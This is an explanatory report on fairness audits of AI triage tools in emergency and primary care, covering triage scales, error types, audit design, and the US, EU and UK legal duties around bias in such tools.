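# Fairness audits of AI triage in healthcare: test design, legal requirements and local measurement

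## AI triage and what a fairness audit checks

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it because staff can't see everyone at once, and taking patients in order of arrival would leave some very sick people waiting behind others with sprained ankles. An AI triage tool either ranks patients by urgency or advises the person who does. A fairness audit checks whether the tool errs more often, or more harmfully, for some groups of patients than for others, and whether its use meets local laws and ethical standards.

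### How a nurse triages a patient

In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The index has five acuity levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). A triage nurse assigns one when the patient arrives.

The nurse first asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing or a shock to restart the heart. If so, the patient is level 1. If not, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, whether the patient is newly confused or drowsy, and whether pain or distress is severe. Any of these makes the patient level 2. Everyone else counts as stable, and for them the nurse instead predicts how many types of resource they will use before leaving the department. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none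 means level 5. Blood tests count as one resource however many the doctor orders, a blood test plus a chest X-ray count as two, and tablets or crutches count as none. A patient who only needs a cut stitched is therefore level 4, and one who has run out of a prescription is level 5. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs. An adult with a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92% may move up a level.

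Levels 1 and 2 describe danger, while levels 3 to 5 largely describe the tests and treatments a patient is expected to need. So if a tool gives women level 4 where it gives men level 3, an auditor has found a difference in predicted care, which may or may not be a difference in risk. The level a nurse assigns is not a reliable standard for comparison either. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses chose the right level only 59% of the time, and others which found that minority and older patients were rated less urgent than they should have been.

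Many European hospitals instead use the Manchester Triage System, which about 20 senior emergency doctors and nurses devised in the 1990s for Manchester's hospitals. The nurse picks one of 53 flowcharts to match the main complaint, such as chest pain, and works down a list of signs and symptoms, called "discriminators", in order of priority until one applies (Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad, 2026, *Manchester Triage System*). That discriminator determines the patient's colour: red (immediate), orange (very urgent), yellow (urgent), green (standard) or blue (non-urgent). The nurse may override the result but has to record why. *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System* (Gräff, Berger and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.0% of patients at University Hospital Bonn in 2023 were green, 29.4% yellow, 15.8% orange, 6.6% blue and 1.2% red.

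Each Manchester colour also has a maximum wait, from 0 minutes for red to 240 for blue, so an auditor can measure a wrong colour as a change in the maximum wait. A patient who should be orange may wait up to 10 minutes, but up to 60 if marked yellow. The ESI sets no waiting times, so the auditor has to take the actual waits from the records, since a level 3 patient may wait half an hour in one department and half a day in another.

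### Four kinds of AI triage

**Risk models on structured records** use the information a nurse records when a patient arrives. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied one such model, TriageGO, in three US emergency departments. TriageGO uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit the patient. Fixed cut-offs turn these probabilities into a recommended triage level from 1 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and the reasons for it within seconds, and makes the decision.

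After the three departments adopted TriageGO, the share of visits assigned to the low-acuity levels, 4 and 5, rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Departments commonly send these patients to a fast track without a bed. Levin and colleagues, several of whom work for companies in the corporate group behind the product, consider the shift a gain in efficiency, and the median stay fell by 19 minutes. A fairness auditor would want to know which patients accounted for the increase and whether they were equally well in every group.

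**Large language models**, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read the complaint in free text along with the vital signs and return an acuity level, usually for the triage nurse. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, tested several methods on 580 patients from a Korean hospital. Three experts had decided the correct levels in hindsight. The best method gave the model 40 similar past cases before each new one and matched the experts 72% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, matched them 47% of the time. The models in that test are now well out of date.

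Language models and risk models overlap. *Psychological safety and perceived risk* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that nine emergency departments in Shanghai have used, which combines machine learning on vital signs with automatic analysis of the complaint text. The tool recommends a triage level, and the nurse decides.

**Imaging tools** sort scans for radiologists. Many radiology departments report scans in the order they arrive. The software analyses each new scan for signs of something urgent, such as bleeding in the skull or a clot in the lung, and moves suspicious ones up the worklist or sends an alert. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, specifies in its *Product Classification* register that this kind of software gives users no other information from the image. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) cites a review of 38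 studies in which reordering the worklist cut the time to a finished report by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for passive notifications. The main risk of reordering is that the software moves a scan with a real emergency down the list.

AI triage can speed up X-ray reports without speeding up care. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at five English hospital trusts that switched prioritisation on or off at random from day to day and analysed 93,326 X-rays. With prioritisation on, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way, and lung cancer was diagnosed no sooner. In a setting like this, an audit that compared only the queue positions of different patient groups would measure something that had little effect on when patients were scanned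 or diagnosed.

**Online and telephone symptom triage** happens before anyone has examined the patient. In England, people answer questions about their main symptom on the NHS 111 website and are advised to go to an emergency department, see a pharmacist, wait for a nurse to call back, or not go anywhere. The telephone service uses the same algorithm, and a call handler with no clinical qualification usually works through it, as HUC's *How does NHS 111 determine the right course of action for a patient?* explains. General chatbots now give similar advice to anyone who types in a symptom.

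Evidence on fairness is thinnest for AI triage. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four prospective studies of such tools with real patients. All four tested rule-based tools, and none compared accuracy between groups of patients, although some had the demographic data to do so. Meanwhile, patients in England sent 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, about three times as many as two years earlier, and AI tools increasingly route these requests.

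### Undertriage and overtriage

Whatever the tool, an auditor scores its decisions against a reference standard, the judgment or outcome that decides whether a decision was right. Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the reference standard supports, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one. If the auditor splits urgency into just high and low, there are four possible results:

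| | Reference standard: high urgency | Reference standard: low urgency |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool assigns high urgency** | Correct | Overtriage |
| **Tool assigns low urgency** | Undertriage | Correct |

Splitting Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels into two groups is convenient but loses information. If the dividing line is between levels 2 and 3, a patient who should be a 3 but gets a 5 counts as correctly triaged.

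*Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of scoring to 288,663 patients whom nurses had triaged at three hospitals in the Netherlands and Portugal. The reference standard combined vital signs, treatment in the department and where the patient went next. Across three bands of urgency, 27% to 44% of adults were overtriaged, depending on the hospital, and 6% to 14% were undertriaged. Under the high/low split, nurses at one hospital recognised 47% of the high-urgency adults and nurses at another recognised 87%. Both hospitals used the same scale, so a good result for a triage method at one site is weak evidence of how it will perform at another.

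The imbalance is partly deliberate, because Manchester's designers preferred rating patients too urgent to rating them not urgent enough. The two errors cause different harms. Undertriage harms the patient concerned, whose heart attack or sepsis goes untreated in the waiting room. Overtriage mostly harms other people by taking beds, staff and scanners away from sicker patients and making crowding worse, though the overtriaged patient may also face needless worry and tests. A tool that overtriages enough patients no longer separates the urgent ones from the rest. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (2026) describes an app using Manchester rules that rated 83.6% of 2,274 stable walk-in patients as urgent or very urgent, while professionals gave those ratings to 54.4%.

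Consumer chatbots have made the more dangerous error, undertriage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) found that OpenAI's health tool undertriaged 52% of the emergencies in a set of written test cases. The tool caught strokes but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within a day or two. A later test of three other chatbots, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), found undertriage in 8% to 22% of high-risk breathing cases. The two tests used different cases, so their results can't be compared to measure progress.

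A fairness auditor therefore has to count undertriage and overtriage separately. Suppose a tool makes errors on 20 of every 100 patients in each of two groups. Undertriage accounts for 15 of the 20 errors in the first group and 5 of the 20 in the second. The tool is 80% accurate for both groups, but patients in the first group are three times as likely to wait too long because of an error.

### How a tool comes to treat groups unequally

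Unequal results can enter at four points.

- **Training labels.** A model learns to predict whatever its developers chose as the label, and a poor label can mislead it about a whole group: Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, recall a widely used healthcare algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it took past healthcare costs as the measure of illness.
- **Inputs.** Some inputs are proxy variables, which carry information about a trait such as sex or race without naming it, as a medication list can, and others are simply less informative for some patients, as in the 12% to 18% drop in performance on Spanish-language descriptions of children's fevers in ReachMD's *AI Driven Triage in Pediatric Emergency Departments* (2026).
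- **Thresholds.** If a tool underestimates risk in one group, a single cut-off for everyone leaves more of that group's sick patients below the line.
- **Staff use.** Nurses who are free to override a recommendation may do so more readily for some patients than for others.

Testing the software alone can detect problems with labels, inputs and thresholds but not the nurses' overrides, so it matters who does the audit.

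### Who carries out an audit

The **provider**, the organisation that develops or supplies the tool, can inspect and change the training data, labels, model and thresholds. It may also have results from many hospitals. It usually can't see what staff did with each recommendation or what happened to the patient afterwards. Its published tests may not break results down by patient group. The US rule on imaging triage software, which FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* reproduces, requires makers to summarise performance by "relevant confounders" and gives lesion and organ characteristics, disease stage and imaging equipment as examples.

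The **deployer**, typically a hospital, holds the recommendation, the nurse's final level, the wait and the outcome for its own patients, but it often cannot see inside the model. It is also the only party that can study the tool on the patients it will serve. This matters a good deal for a product like TriageGO, which runs a separate algorithm for each site. Hospitals already audit human triage on their own patients. Bonn checks whether nurses used the right flowchart and discriminators in a random 2% of assessments, then discusses the results with individual nurses. At its 2023 volume, 2% is about 780 assessments, of which roughly nine would be red. That sample is large enough for training nurses but far too small to compare red patients by ethnicity.

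An **outside party**, such as a university team, a regulator or a hired auditor, has less reason to want a good result, but sees only what others publish or hand over. Young and Matthews, for example, used records from a Boston emergency department that researchers can obtain for study. They turned the records into short case descriptions and had five language models assign ESI levels. They then ran a counterfactual test, repeating each case with only the patient's gender and a matching first name changed. Before running any model, they set 5% as the highest acceptable flip rate, the share of pairs in which the level changes. All five models exceeded it, with rates between 9.9% and 43.8%. The study shows that the models respond to gender, but not how a hospital's use of one would affect its patients, because no nurses took part and no patients were being triaged.

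### The stages of an audit

The review of children's triage that ReachMD summarises places equity audits within a longer programme of local validation, staged introduction, monitoring and incident reporting. It has reason to put local validation before deployment: when researchers tested tools on outside data, calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate of the outcome, held up in only two of eight studies. The fairness audit itself runs roughly in this order:

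1. Establish which laws apply where the tool runs, and which patient characteristics they protect.
2. Write a protocol that fixes the groups, the measures and the acceptable differences before anyone sees results.
3. Choose the reference standard for a correct triage decision.
4. Choose how to compare undertriage, overtriage and calibration between groups.
5. Run counterfactual tests if the tool is a language model. These can start early, because the tester writes the patient's characteristics into the case.
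6. Obtain reliable demographic data for real patients.
7. Calculate the measures at the site itself, and work out how much the small groups can support.
8. Monitor the tool and the staff who use it, correct any disparities, and test again after each correction.

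## Legal requirements in the United States

No federal law requires hospitals to run fairness audits of their triage tools. The pressure to run them comes mainly from civil rights law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive funds from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). These six traits are the protected characteristics in an audit based on federal law. The rules apply to any provider that takes Medicare payments (DLA Piper, 2024), which includes nearly every emergency department. They usually don't apply to the company that built the tool, and the hospital is responsible for the tool's effects on its patients.

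### The rule on decision-support tools

In May 2024 the department's Office for Civil Rights published a rule implementing Section 1557. One part of it, 45 CFR 92.210, deals with "patient care decision support tools", which means any tool or method, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. A language model qualifies, and so does the printed flowchart of the Emergency Severity Index. There are three clauses:

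- **Clause (a)** forbids a hospital to discriminate on any of the six grounds through its use of such a tool. It took effect on July 5, 2024.
- **Clause (b)** gives the hospital an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify uses of tools with "input variables or factors that measure" one of the six traits.
- **Clause (c)** requires reasonable efforts, for each tool identified under (b), to mitigate the risk of discrimination from its use. Clauses (b) and (c) took effect on May 1, 2025.

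Clause (a) applies whatever the tool's inputs are, but (b) and (c) depend on them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). TriageGO, a risk model, uses age and sex, so a hospital running it must identify it under (b) and address the risk under (c). It also uses a list of the patient's medical problems, which will often record a disability. The inputs its evaluators described do not include race.

### What counts as a reasonable effort

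The most detailed official account of these duties is *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, an open letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights of January 10, 2025. To identify risky tools, the office suggested reading its own discussion of known problems, searching the medical literature, using or building a register of AI tools, and asking vendors which variables their products use. It did not require any particular step.

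The office also suggested that staff test whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of race, sex or another protected trait. If a vendor won't disclose a new tool's inputs, the hospital's IT staff could run this test before the tool goes live. This comes close to requiring a counterfactual test, but the office said only that a hospital's policy "could" include it.

The office's suggestions for mitigation include written policies on how staff use the tool, a way for staff to override and report doubtful decisions, training, a complaints procedure, telling patients about tools that pose a risk, and auditing performance in "real world" scenarios. So an audit is one of several ways to comply. A hospital that relied only on a one-off vendor audit would have a weak case, since clause (b) describes the duty as ongoing and the office's list includes monitoring.

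The office would judge each hospital case by case, expecting more of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than of a small clinic. It would consider what information was available when the hospital used the tool, what the developer had disclosed, whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools, and whether it used the tool as the developer intended or had customised it. Customisation matters for triage because hospitals often adapt a model to local patients or change its cut-offs, and may then find it harder to rely on the vendor's testing. The office also expects race to receive closer scrutiny than age, because it considers race "more suspect" as an input and age more often has a clinical purpose.

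The letter's current authority is less certain, because the office issued it ten days before the change of administration, under a director who has since been replaced, and such letters don't bind the courts. The rule behind it is more secure. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only so far as they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists the affected provisions, which don't include section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. Neither that notice nor the office's July 2026 announcement on race discrimination withdrew the letter. A hospital can reasonably use the letter as a checklist, but the office may no longer accept everything in it. The court's decision also affects which groups an auditor compares for legal purposes. The rule still covers gaps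 between men and women, but the office says it can't enforce the provisions that covered gender identity.

### When race is not an input

Suppose a hospital finds that its triage tool takes race as an input and undertriages Black patients, so the vendor removes race and retrains the model. The undertriage may well continue if proxy variables for race remain or if the training label was at fault. Clause (a) still applies, but clause (b) no longer requires the hospital to identify the tool on account of race, because none of its inputs measures race. Clause (c) covers only tools identified under (b), so the hospital's specific duties on race end even if the disparity remains. DLA Piper raised a version of this problem in 2024, observing that the rule did not directly address implicit bias, which the firm thought accounted for much of the bias in healthcare AI.

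Clause (c) may narrow this gap. It requires a hospital to mitigate "the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use", without limiting this to the trait the tool measures. Almost every triage tool uses age. If a hospital must identify a tool because it uses age, the clause, read literally, also requires the hospital to mitigate the tool's risk of racial discrimination. A hospital's lawyers could argue for this reading or a narrower one. The letter gives the narrower reading some support, since the office wrote that mitigation may vary with the input variable and that age may need little of it.

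One of the letter's examples goes beyond the text of the rule. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through a fingertip clip, don't take race as an input, but they can overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. The office described them as tools for which hospitals may have to mitigate that risk. It suggested training staff to look for other signs of breathing trouble and auditing whether they do so.

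That example applies directly to triage. If a patient's true oxygen level is 90% but the oximeter reads 93%, the reading is above the Emergency Severity Index's 92% cut-off, so neither the nurse nor a risk model that uses the reading has low oxygen as a reason to raise the patient's priority. Removing race from the model would not correct the reading.

### How the rule applies to free text

Clause (b) is easy to apply to a risk model with a fixed list of inputs, but harder to apply to a language model, whose input may be a nurse's note beginning "68-year-old Black man, uses a wheelchair, chest pain since this morning". The hospital could argue that the model's only input is text, which doesn't measure anything. A better reading is that a note stating someone's race supplies race as a factor, because otherwise a developer could avoid the duty by writing the same data fields as a sentence.

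Indirect clues are harder to classify. A first name, a request for an interpreter or a home address may suggest race or national origin, but it is a stretch to say that a name "measures" race. A mention of sickle cell disease may also suggest race, but a triage nurse needs to know about it. How these clues are classified will seldom determine whether the rule applies, because triage notes nearly always give age and sex. The classification does matter if the hospital treats the mitigation duty as limited to the traits it has identified.

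If the office's suggested test shows that the acuity level changes when only the patient's stated sex changes, as it did with all five language models in the Boston counterfactual test, the hospital can hardly maintain that sex is not a factor. But a model that gives the same answer whether the note says "Black" or "white" may still undertriage Black patients because of how nurses describe their symptoms.

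### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The meaning of discrimination under clause (a) depends on the distinction in American civil rights law between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as a hospital would if it chose a tool that lowered the urgency of Black patients' cases because they were Black. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification. If a tool assigns less urgent levels to patients with few recorded visits, and Black patients have fewer recorded visits because they have had less access to care, the tool has a disparate impact unless the hospital can justify the practice.

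One of the main federal laws on race is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. For decades, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had Title VI regulations that covered disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced a final rule ending disparate-impact liability under those regulations, effective immediately.

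LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, described the provisions that were removed. One prohibited criteria or methods of administration that had the effect of discriminating by race. Another required recipients of federal money to take affirmative action to overcome the effects of their own past discrimination. A third allowed recipients to give special consideration to race so that a programme would reach groups it was serving poorly.

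In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which left enforcement to the government. LeadingAge concluded that people with such claims are "effectively without recourse under Title VI" now that the health department has dropped the provisions too.

### The arguments over the change

The Department of Justice (2025), which coordinates Title VI across the federal government, defended the policy at length when it removed similar provisions from its own regulations in December 2025. The Supreme Court has read Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, and Congress gave agencies the power to write regulations that "effectuate" the statute. The department first argued that a regulation goes beyond that power if it forbids what the statute permits. It added that an agency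 can no longer rely on its own broader reading since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court overturned the doctrine of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes.

The department's other main argument was constitutional. An organisation may be liable for a racial gap that it did not intend and doesn't know about. To protect itself, it has to pay for an investigation, sort people by race and perhaps treat them differently by race to close the gap. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection generally forbids that last step. HHS argued similarly in July that the old provisions had encouraged "racial balancing".

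The Justice Department has a strong case on the statute, but *Sandoval* didn't settle the question. The Court assumed in that case that the regulations were valid, but said they were in "considerable tension" with its earlier decisions. The history can also support either side. The department stressed that Congress never amended Title VI to add disparate-impact liability. But by the department's own account, the government's first model regulations already covered discriminatory effects in December 1964, five months after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act. Congress didn't amend Title VI to remove such provisions in the following six decades either.

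The constitutional argument applies less well to triage software than to hiring quotas, for example. The developers of the healthcare algorithm that used past costs as its label could correct it by choosing a better measure of illness, without using patients' race in the model. Under the old provisions, a hospital could also defend itself by justifying the practice that caused the gap. The argument is stronger against a correction that sets different cut-offs for different races.

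The strongest reason to keep disparate-impact liability is that software errors are rarely deliberate. A model that learns from a bad label or sparse records can undertriage one group for years without anyone at the vendor or hospital intending it. An intent standard limits Title VI to tools designed to discriminate, which are rarer than discriminatory tools that nobody checked. The department also issued its July rule without first inviting public comment, so hospitals and patients had no formal chance to raise this objection.

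### What is left for race

HHS said in July that its Office for Civil Rights will still consider statistics on racial disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. A hospital could face questions about its intent if an audit found that its tool undertriaged Black patients and managers didn't change the tool. But knowing about the disparity would not by itself prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court required proof that a decision-maker acted because of the harm to a group and not merely in spite of it.

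This gives a hospital's lawyers a reason to be nervous about an audit, because an investigator can ask for a written record of a disparity. But clauses (b) and (c) give the hospital a reason to audit, because a hospital that avoids measuring its tools to avoid bad news will struggle to show that it made reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk.

The law is unsettled on whether Section 1557 itself forbids unintended racial disparities. LeadingAge noted that the July change was limited to Title VI, and 92.210 still stands. But Congress wrote Section 1557 by reference to older laws and took its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. Under one reading, each protected trait keeps the standard of the law it came from, so race claims now need proof of intent. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit took this approach in a disability case, *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee*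 (2019). Under the other reading, Congress created a single new standard for healthcare, as a federal trial court in Minnesota held in *Rumble v. Fairview Health Services* (2015).

The first reading seems more likely to prevail for now. It fits the way Congress drafted the section, and an April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A federal office bound by that order is unlikely to bring a test case against this reading. A later administration could bring one, and it may examine triage decisions that hospitals are making today.

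### Disability, age and the rationing of intensive care

The July rule did not change the regulations on disability or age discrimination. The health department's regulations under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bars disability discrimination in federally funded programmes, and under the Age Discrimination Act have their own language on discriminatory effects. It is unclear how much this language helps a patient who sues. The Supreme Court assumed in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985) that Section 504 reaches at least some unintended effects, while the Sixth Circuit held in the *BlueCross* case that it doesn't. Age law also allows more justified distinctions, which triage needs because a fever means something different in a newborn than in an adult.

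Disability law matters most to triage when there aren't enough ventilators or intensive care beds. Crisis standards of care are plans for deciding who gets them, and they aim for the best outcome for patients as a group. The obvious way for such a plan to discriminate is to exclude people by diagnosis. An old Alabama plan, for example, described people with severe intellectual disabilities as possibly poor candidates for ventilators. The Office for Civil Rights closed a complaint about it in April 2020, after the state agreed to remove the plan from its websites and not to use such criteria.

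A scoring system can produce a similar result without naming any disability. Many states' plans used the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems. One component is the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which patients lose points if they don't open their eyes, speak or move normally. Someone with cerebral palsy who has never been able to speak loses points for speech even when healthy. The score therefore makes that patient look sicker and less likely to survive than another patient with equally severe pneumonia. Looking sicker moves a patient forward in ordinary triage, but under a plan that gives priority to those most likely to survive, it can prevent the patient from getting a ventilator.

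The civil rights office used a crisis standards flowchart as its first example in the January 2025 letter. It wrote that such a flowchart may discriminate if it screens out disabled people by predicting their response to treatment without assessing them individually, or if it makes no allowance for how a disability or the patient's age affects the scored factors or the time the patient needs to respond. The second point applies to plans that give each patient a trial period on a ventilator and then reassess. A patient whose lungs recover slowly because of a long-standing condition may need a longer trial.

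For an auditor, this means equal error rates are not enough. A survival model could be well calibrated for disabled patients as a group and still fail this standard, because the law requires an individual assessment. The auditor should check whether staff can enter a patient's usual condition, whether the tool uses it, and whether a clinician can correct the score before it affects a decision. These checks matter particularly for AI tools, because a model that receives only the total score cannot disregard the points lost by a patient who never speaks, whereas a doctor who knows this can.

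### The end of federal model cards

A hospital can't do much of this without knowing what is inside the tool. From January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 gave hospitals some of that information. The rule, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued in January 2024, set conditions for certifying electronic health record software. Nearly all hospitals use certified software, partly because they need it for Medicare's interoperability programmes.

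Certified products that came with a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", known in the field as a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and funded the tool, its intended population, its training data, its known risks, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The card also covered demographic validation (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

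ONC abolished the requirement in October 2026 through a rule called HTI-5. Developers no longer have to supply model cards or carry out the risk management that went with them. The main provisions take effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule. Hospitals that want to keep their existing model cards should save copies before then.

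ONC gave its reasons in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). Software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards. ONC had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, or that the cards had led anyone to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local data. It had estimated that more transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis detection alone, but it now believed these benefits weren't appearing. The requirements also applied to certified record systems but left out many other companies selling similar AI.

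The last complaint is fair, and it limits what hospitals are losing, because a hospital that bought a triage tool from a separate company may never have had a model card for it. The evidence about whether hospitals used the cards is weaker. The cards had been available for less than a year when ONC wrote the proposal, and a hospital that turned down a product after reading its card would have had little reason to announce it. Nonalgorithmic reported that most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, and that some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. The $1.55 billion that HHS expects to save is for the whole rule, which also drops 14 certification criteria.

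HTI-5 doesn't change hospitals' duty under 92.210, but it makes compliance harder by leaving them with less information. The civil rights office recommended asking vendors about input variables, and the cards were a standard source of answers. ONC defended the change partly by saying that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule.

As a remedy, Nonalgorithmic suggests putting the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with each update. For a triage audit, the most useful terms would be a full list of inputs, results by patient group, the origin of the training label and notice of any change to the model or its cut-offs.

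### When the FDA regulates a triage tool

The FDA regulates imaging triage software as a medical device. The status of tools that work from the patient's record is less clear, because Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional who can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the software. A symptom checker for patients doesn't qualify, because its users aren't acting as health professionals.

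Time pressure makes it harder for emergency triage tools to qualify for the exemption. A nurse with 20 people in the waiting room may see the reasons for a recommendation but have no time to weigh them. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software treats time-critical use as a reason to doubt that a professional can review a recommendation independently. A tool that warns of an imminent crisis is therefore more likely to count as a device than one that helps a doctor choose a treatment over several days. Many triage recommendations fall between the two, and whether the tool counts as a device can depend on how the provider describes its intended use.

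If a tool went through FDA review, an auditor may find a public summary of its testing. Many decision-support tools inside health record systems fall outside device review. Nonalgorithmic concluded that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for these tools.

### State law

States have taken different approaches, and the law has changed quickly. Colorado's AI act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including those that help decide access to healthcare, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this to include unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment. The state postponed the act, then replaced it in 2026 with SB 26-189. A Colorado hospital that planned its audit around the 2024 duties needs to check the plan against the new law.

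The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. If an audit found that a Houston hospital's tool undertriaged Hispanic patients, that finding alone would not put the hospital in breach of the act, though the hospital would still have its federal duties under 92.210.

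## Legal requirements in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union regulates triage software directly through its 2024 AI Act, which sets duties for the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. The heaviest duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law, so auditors there work mainly from equality law and medical device law. In both places, a hospital can discriminate unlawfully without intending to. The US health department has dropped this principle from its Title VI rules on race.

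In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and gave hospitals new permission to use sensitive data in bias tests. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the wording now in force.

### How a triage tool becomes high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use of AI. A risk model or language model that recommends acuity levels in an emergency department fits that description. The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027.

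A tool is also high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects this rule to cover the vast majority of AI devices, except for a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves. Imaging worklist software will usually be high-risk under this rule. The duties for these devices start on 2 August 2028.

Many emergency triage tools will meet both descriptions. The Act's article on dates has no special rule for tools that meet both, so a hospital should plan for December 2027. Two of the hospital's duties, assessing effects on fundamental rights and telling patients about the system, apply only to Annex III uses.

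A provider can argue that an Annex III tool poses no significant risk because, for example, it only does preparatory work and a nurse decides. But this exception does not cover systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated predictions about a person's health, which triage models make, so few providers are likely to succeed with this argument.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who adapts a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to assign acuity levels would therefore have those duties as well as its own as a deployer.

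The high-risk duties apply to tools already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant start date, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A private hospital could in principle keep using an unchanged tool from 2026 indefinitely.

Device makers' industry associations wanted AI requirements to apply to them only through device law, and the European Parliament proposed an amendment that would have done much of this. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (March 2026) objected that device law assesses safety and performance without fully addressing unequal outcomes between patient groups, and that it puts no comparable duties on hospitals. The final law kept devices under the Act. Manufacturers complained, fairly, about having to meet two sets of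 rules, and the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duties may be limited where device law already gives equal protection. But Health Action International had the better argument on fairness, because device law can do little about a nurse who overrides the tool more readily for some patients than for others.

Taylor Wessing notes that a European Commission proposal of December 2025, still pending when the firm wrote, would make device law the main framework for medical devices and limit how far the AI Act applies to them. A hospital planning a 2028 audit of imaging software should check the outcome of the proposal.

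### What the Act requires on bias

Five articles matter most to a fairness audit:

| Article | Who owes the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; reduce them; test against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| 10: data | Provider | Examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination; take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them; use data that represent the intended patients and setting |
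| 15: accuracy | Provider | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions; control feedback loops if the system keeps learning |
| 26: use | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; monitor it; report risks and suspend use |
| 27: fundamental rights | Public bodies and private providers of public services, for most Annex III uses | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |

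Article 10 of the EU AI Act addresses bad training labels by requiring providers to examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under this rule, the developers of the American algorithm that used healthcare costs to measure illness would have had to defend that choice.

The feedback loops described in Article 15 are a danger in triage. Suppose a tool undertriages older patients with vague symptoms. Doctors order fewer tests for them, so some serious illnesses go unrecorded. If the developer retrains the tool on those records, it learns to underestimate how ill such patients are and gives them even lower priority.

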